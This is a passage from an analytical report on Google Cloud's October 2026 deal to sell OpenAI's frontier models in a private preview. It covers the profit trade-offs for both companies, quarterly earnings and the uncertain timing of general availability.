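The main argument for doing so, made by Leone, is that customers pay Google for its platform whichever model they choose. Suppose a retailer spends $5 million a year with Google on storage, databases and security, and wants to spend $1 million on OpenAI's models. If Google doesn't sell them, the retailer can buy them from Amazon. Google then misses the $1 million and, more seriously, risks losing the $5 million. An agent that answers questions about sales needs access to the sales data, so the retailer may copy the data to Amazon and later decide it no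 longer needs the copy at Google.

By October, Google was the only one of the three big US clouds that did not sell OpenAI's frontier models. Fried also saw the agreement as a way for Google to win business that might otherwise go to Amazon or Microsoft.

Demand for OpenAI's models was another reason for Google to sell them. Most business spending on AI goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, 凤凰网 reported, citing data from Ramp, which issues company credit cards. Google already sold Anthropic's models, so OpenAI's were the obvious gap in its catalogue. However, Ramp's data covers only its own customers, who may differ from the large companies that sign long contracts with Google.

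Reuters reported that Google was positioning its cloud unit as a neutral platform, and Kurian had earlier told Reuters that Google Cloud welcomes any model popular with developers. But Google does not offer Gemini through Amazon or Microsoft, which gives customers a reason to choose Google Cloud. Offering OpenAI's models as well removes one reason for those customers to leave.

### How much Gemini business Google can afford to lose

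A drawback for Google is that some customers will buy GPT-6 Astra instead of Gemini. Google probably earns more from a dollar spent on Gemini, since it doesn't have to pay another developer. Whether the deal is worthwhile for Google depends on how many OpenAI sales replace Gemini sales and how much Google earns from each kind of sale.

For every dollar that customers spend on OpenAI's models through Google, let d be the fraction that they would otherwise have spent on Gemini. Google earns a profit of a on each dollar of OpenAI sales and g on each dollar of Gemini sales. The rest of the money, 1 − d, would have gone to another cloud provider, and let r be the profit on storage and other services that Google would have lost along with each of those dollars. Google comes out ahead if:

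a + (1 − d)r > dg

which is the same as:

d < (a + r) / (g + r)

The table shows the break-even point for some invented profits, assuming that Google earns 50 cents on a dollar of Gemini sales.

| Google's profit on a dollar of OpenAI sales | Profit on other services that it would have lost | Google gains if less than this share replaces Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cents | None | 4% |
| 20 cents | None | 40% |
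| 2 cents | 30 cents | 40% |
| 20 cents | 30 cents | 62.5% |

If Google earned only a small marketplace fee and had no other business at stake, the deal would be bad unless almost none of the sales replaced Gemini sales. If it also kept 30 cents of profit on other services, it could afford for 40% of the sales to replace Gemini sales. Leone is in effect claiming that r is large, which is plausible for a company with years of data on Google Cloud but less so for a start-up that uses Google only to call models.

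The share of OpenAI sales that replace Gemini sales may be fairly low because Google already sold Claude. Customers dissatisfied with Gemini had a good alternative in Model Garden before October, so some OpenAI sales will replace Claude sales instead. Each of those still costs Google some money, since it owns part of Anthropic, but much less than losing a Gemini sale.

The formula only covers short-run profit. OpenAI can use its income from Google's customers to develop models that compete with Gemini, and customers who build their agents around OpenAI's models may not come back when Gemini improves. Google would have to weigh these risks knowing that OpenAI could reach many of the same companies through Amazon and Microsoft anyway.

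Leone thinks the models will matter less as every cloud gets them. He told Fried that the advantage would then go to "whoever does the best job with a company's data, governance, and costs". If he is right, OpenAI's models are unlikely to win Google many customers for long, because Amazon and Microsoft have them too. Offering the models would mainly let Google compete on the services around them.

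### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI wants more business customers, and many of them buy through a cloud provider. When the Microsoft contract changed in April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote on LinkedIn that its products would now be available "across all clouds", as w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access* reported. Anthropic had already sold this way on a large scale, getting almost half of its 2025 revenue through Amazon and Google.

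In October, OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and preparing to go public, according to 凤凰网. Investors would presumably like it to depend less on Microsoft, though neither OpenAI nor Google gave this as a reason for the deal.

OpenAI gives up part of the revenue when it sells through Google, but neither company has disclosed the split. The table shows what OpenAI would have left from a $1 million sale at two possible rates, if it owes Microsoft 20% of what it receives and has not reached the cap.

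| How the customer buys | OpenAI receives | Microsoft's share | OpenAI has left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from OpenAI | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Through Google, which keeps 2% | $980,000 | $196,000 | $784,000 |
| Through Google, which keeps 20% | $800,000 | $160,000 | $640,000 |

The 2% is Google's published fee for ordinary software sales of this size, and the 20% is a guess at what it might keep if it also supplies the computing. The higher rate isn't necessarily worse for OpenAI, because on a direct sale OpenAI has to pay for the computing itself. If that costs $300,000, OpenAI keeps $500,000, compared with $640,000 if Google covers the computing out of its 20%.

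OpenAI could also lose revenue when existing customers start buying its models through Google. If companies that now pay OpenAI $10 million directly made that switch and Google kept 20%, OpenAI would receive $2 million less. Ignoring computing costs, it would need $2.5 million of new sales through Google to make up the difference.

### Competing with Claude and Gemini in the same catalogue

The deal gets OpenAI into Google's catalogue, but as Fried pointed out, OpenAI still has to persuade companies to choose its models over Google's and Anthropic's. The convenience of buying through Google will bring OpenAI customers, but it will also make it easier for them to switch to a competitor. A company that buys GPT-6 Astra through Google already has a contract that can cover Claude and Gemini, while one that buys directly from OpenAI needs a new contract to try Claude.

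OpenAI's competitors were also ahead of it on Google Cloud in October. Morange listed Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, among that month's launches, and companies could already use Claude in production there. A company choosing a model for a November product launch could not safely have planned on GPT-6 Astra. Once a company has tested its prompts and trained its staff on Claude, OpenAI will have to offer a clear improvement to get it to switch.

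OpenAI has some advantages. Many developers already know Codex and ChatGPT, and some companies have built software for OpenAI's models on another cloud. These companies might move that software to Google with few changes, whereas switching to Gemini would mean testing everything again.

### The October results

Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly results on 28 October, a week after the announcement. The quarter had ended on 30 September, so the results include no sales from the new agreement, but they show each company's position when Google and OpenAI made it.

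Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, or from about 24% to 36% of revenue. Revenue growth had already reached 82% in the second quarter, Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Google Cloud achieved this growth without OpenAI's frontier models, which supports Leone's view that Google acted from confidence.

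Google was also spending heavily on data centres and other equipment. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, put Alphabet's capital spending at a record $51.4 billion for the quarter, which left free cash flow at negative $9.1 billion. Google needs paying customers for these machines, and requests to GPT-6 Astra keep them busy just as requests to Gemini do. Selling OpenAI's models is most attractive to Google when it has machines to spare, because when capacity is short, a request to Astra may take up a machine that could have earned more by running Gemini.

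Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, reporting $33.2 billion, up 48%, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Losing exclusivity in April had evidently not stopped Azure from growing, although Google had not yet begun to compete for these sales. Azure's revenue is not directly comparable with Google Cloud's, which looks only slightly smaller but includes Google's Workspace office software.

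Microsoft also earned $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter, about 11% of its total revenue. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) cites TechCrunch's account of Microsoft's filing with the US financial regulator for this figure. Microsoft had earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the entire previous financial year. The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion over the quarter.

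The reported $10 billion combines OpenAI's revenue share payments with other business, such as cloud services, without a breakdown, so it can't be used to estimate what Microsoft might earn from sales through Google. It does show that Microsoft still had a very large stake in OpenAI's growth after giving up exclusivity. In October 2025, OpenAI had also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. But when a Google customer uses GPT-6 Astra on Google's machines, Microsoft gets at most a share of the revenue and misses the income from running the model.

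Alphabet's later results may not show much about the deal either. A $1 million sale would add $1 million to Google Cloud's revenue if Google records the full price, but only $20,000 if it records just a 2% fee. Google does not appear to have said which method it will use for OpenAI's models, so even a large change in its cloud revenue would be hard to attribute to them.

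## From private preview to general availability

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI said that general availability of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on Google Cloud was planned "in the coming weeks". By early December, more than six weeks later, Google does not appear to have made any of them generally available. Only companies that Google had admitted to its private preview could use the models through Google Cloud, and only for testing.

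### What the preview allowed

Digital Matters reported that companies could request access through a form linked by OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published the criteria for access or the number of customers admitted, so applicants could not tell how long they would wait.

During the preview, approved customers could call the models through Google's APIs for development and internal testing, but not in production, according to EconoTimes. For example, an airline could use GPT-6.1 Sol to build an assistant that answers passengers' questions about lost luggage, run it on last year's questions and have staff check the answers, but it could not put the assistant on its website.

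The rule is harder to apply to Codex. If a developer at the airline uses Codex through Google to fix the booking system, the model never runs in production, but the code it wrote does. The ban on "production deployments" that EconoTimes reported would seem to permit the fix, but Google's general guidance that customers should use previews only in test environments would seem to forbid it. The airline should ask Google before its developers start routinely using Codex this way.

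### "Now available"

Other coverage, like Slashdot's, reported the models as already on sale. The opening summary of *OpenAI Models on Google Cloud* (Ganglani, 2026) called them "now available", although the article's description said they "are coming". *Google Cloud now offers OpenAI models for businesses* (Radar Digital, 2026) mentioned the private preview directly under the headline, but anyone who saw only the title in search results would have missed it.

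Google's own October recap was no clearer. Morange listed the OpenAI models without saying they were in preview, but described the Anthropic-run version of Claude as generally available and Gemini for government services as a preview. A reader could reasonably have assumed the unlabeled OpenAI models were generally available too.

### What changes at general availability

Google Cloud publishes definitions of its launch stages. The table compares the October preview with what those definitions lead a customer to expect later.

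| | Private preview | General availability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use the models | Customers that Google has approved | In principle, all customers |
| Production use | No | Yes |
| Technical support | No commitment | Expected, but terms for OpenAI's models unpublished |
| Service guarantee | None | Yes, where one applies |
| Features | Possibly incomplete | Ready for production |
| Price | Unpublished | Normally public |

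The service guarantee is a service-level agreement (SLA), in which the provider promises a level of reliability and usually gives customers a credit if it falls short. A guarantee of 99.9% uptime over a 30-day month, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Google does not appear to have published a figure for OpenAI's models. If the airline's test assistant stops working for a day during the preview, Google owes the airline nothing, which is one good reason not to let passengers use the assistant during that period.

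Google Cloud doesn't appear to have said whether customers in the preview pay for their tokens. It also didn't announce a final price for OpenAI's models at the preview stage, although *And then there were two* (2020) said the company would typically do so to help customers decide whether to adopt a product. Another restricted test on the same platform, of a tool for governing agents that run outside Google Cloud, is free, though customers still pay for the other Google products they use with it.

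EconoTimes described purchases through Marketplace in the future tense, so a company whose spend commitment ends on 31 December cannot count on spending the remainder on OpenAI tokens.

"Private preview" is not one of the two launch stages, preview and general availability, that Google kept when it simplified its system in 2020. The closest match is "early access", which Google Cloud still describes on its launch stages page. Early access is by invitation, may require testers to sign confidentiality terms, and comes with no guarantee that Google will release the product. But it is mainly for prototypes, whereas GPT-6 Astra was already on sale elsewhere and OpenAI had announced a plan for general availability. If Google imposed similar confidentiality terms on the private preview, customers in it may not be free to discuss it.

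General availability can also be narrower than the definition suggests. These examples come from Google Cloud's release notes for the Agent Platform:

- Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a model for defensive security work, became generally available on 23 November, but only to customers approved through a Google programme.
- Grok 4.7 became generally available on Google's global endpoint and in the United States. The entry does not mention a European endpoint, so a company that has to process its data in Europe might still have had to wait.
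- Google's Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech models became generally available on 26 October, but two of their features, voice design and voice replication, stayed in preview.

OpenAI's offerings could also arrive piecemeal, perhaps with the models first and the Codex connection later. Google has not published which regions will have the models, so a European airline would need to check the region as well as the launch stage.

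### The release notes since October

Google's release notes contain no entry for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Luna between early August and 23 November. The only entry for 21 October, the day of the announcement, is an update to CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in code.

The preview's absence from the notes is evidence of almost nothing about the preview itself. Google opened it in October but left it out, probably because the notes are meant to cover "production updates". Google does not apply that rule strictly, since the notes include an entry on 11 November for the restricted test of the agent governance tool, with a request form. But it could have admitted hundreds more customers to the OpenAI preview without recording it there.

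The missing entry is much better evidence that general availability had not arrived. Over the same months, Google recorded new models from Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and even smaller changes in access, such as removing the approval requirement for AlphaGenome on 17 November. It would be odd for Google to leave out the full launch of OpenAI's frontier models.

Still, Google's release notes do sometimes omit a full launch. They have no entry for the Anthropic-run version of Claude, probably because Google does not operate it. They could conceivably omit OpenAI's models too, whose day-to-day operator is still undisclosed.

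The missing entry makes it less likely that Google had launched the models by 23 November, by an amount that depends on how often Google leaves such launches out of the notes. For a rough calculation, suppose someone put the chance of a launch at 50% before looking at the notes, and that Google leaves out one such launch in five. Out of 100 such cases, 50 would be launches, 10 of them unlisted, and the other 50 would have no launch and no entry. Launches would then make up 10 of the 60 cases without an entry, so the chance falls to about 17%. If Google leaves out only one launch in 20, it falls to about 5%.

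EconoTimes reported on 23 October that Google had given no date for general availability, and no report of a launch appears to have followed by early December. That makes it even less likely that a launch has happened, since both companies would want customers to know about it and the press covered even the preview widely.

The release notes remain the latest dated evidence from Google. Its list of partner models is also useful because it includes public previews as well as finished products. A version from around September labels Grok 4.6 "Preview". Each model also has a page in Google Cloud's Model Garden, where a customer planning a launch can check its stage before relying on a news story.

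### How long other models waited

Five models from other developers entered preview between early August and the October announcement, according to Google's release notes. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's three models for comparison.

| Model | Preview began | General availability | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 21 August | 18 September | 28 days |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 24 August | No entry by 23 November | At least 91 days |
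| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 24 September | No entry by 23 November | At least 60 days |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 30 September | 27 October | 27 days |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 October | No entry by 23 November | At least 40 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | No preview listed | 9 November | None |
| OpenAI's three models | 21 October (private) | No entry by 23 November | At least 33 days |

Judging by the two Grok models, four weeks seems a normal time to reach general availability. On that schedule, OpenAI's models would have become generally available on 17 or 18 November, but the release notes don't indicate that they did.

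Only two of the five, the Grok models, had an entry for general availability. Averaging only their waits would be misleading, because the other three had already waited longer without one. The median wait across all five is at least 40 days. The OpenAI models had waited 33 days by 23 November, so they were not late by that standard.

Five models are a small sample, and both of the quick ones came from the same developer. Grok 4.7 followed Grok 4.6 by only a few weeks, so Google and xAI had just been through the same process, whereas the OpenAI service was new. The five earlier models also seem to have been in previews that customers could join without an invitation. A private preview normally comes earlier in a product's development, and Google could add a public preview before general availability, which would lengthen the wait. Neither Google nor OpenAI has mentioned plans for one.

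Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale in Model Garden on its release day, so Google does not put every outside model through a preview, even a very capable one. However, Google had offered Claude Fable 5 since June and Claude Fable 5.1 since 1 September, so the contract, billing and technical connection were already in place. Claude is therefore a better guide to OpenAI's later releases on Google Cloud than to its first. Those later models could arrive within days of release, with no new preview.

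Amazon's 34-day wait is the better guide to the timing of the first launch. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's customers had also been led to expect broader availability "within weeks". A 34-day wait at Google would have ended on 24 November, one day after the latest entry in the release notes, so it is impossible to tell from the notes alone whether Google matched Amazon's pace. But no launch had been reported by early December, which suggests that it did not.

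Google's previews last about six months on average, according to its definitions, and six months from 21 October would be late April 2027. That average covers everything from databases to security tools, and OpenAI's phrase "coming weeks" suggests a much earlier release. The airline could reasonably plan its tests for December, but promising passengers the assistant on a particular date in January would be risky.

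Neither company has explained the wait. GPT-6.2's release on 17 November, which Riley covered, may have given them a reason to update the line-up first. They may also have wanted to finish the planned data protections, which Google was still working on after the announcement.
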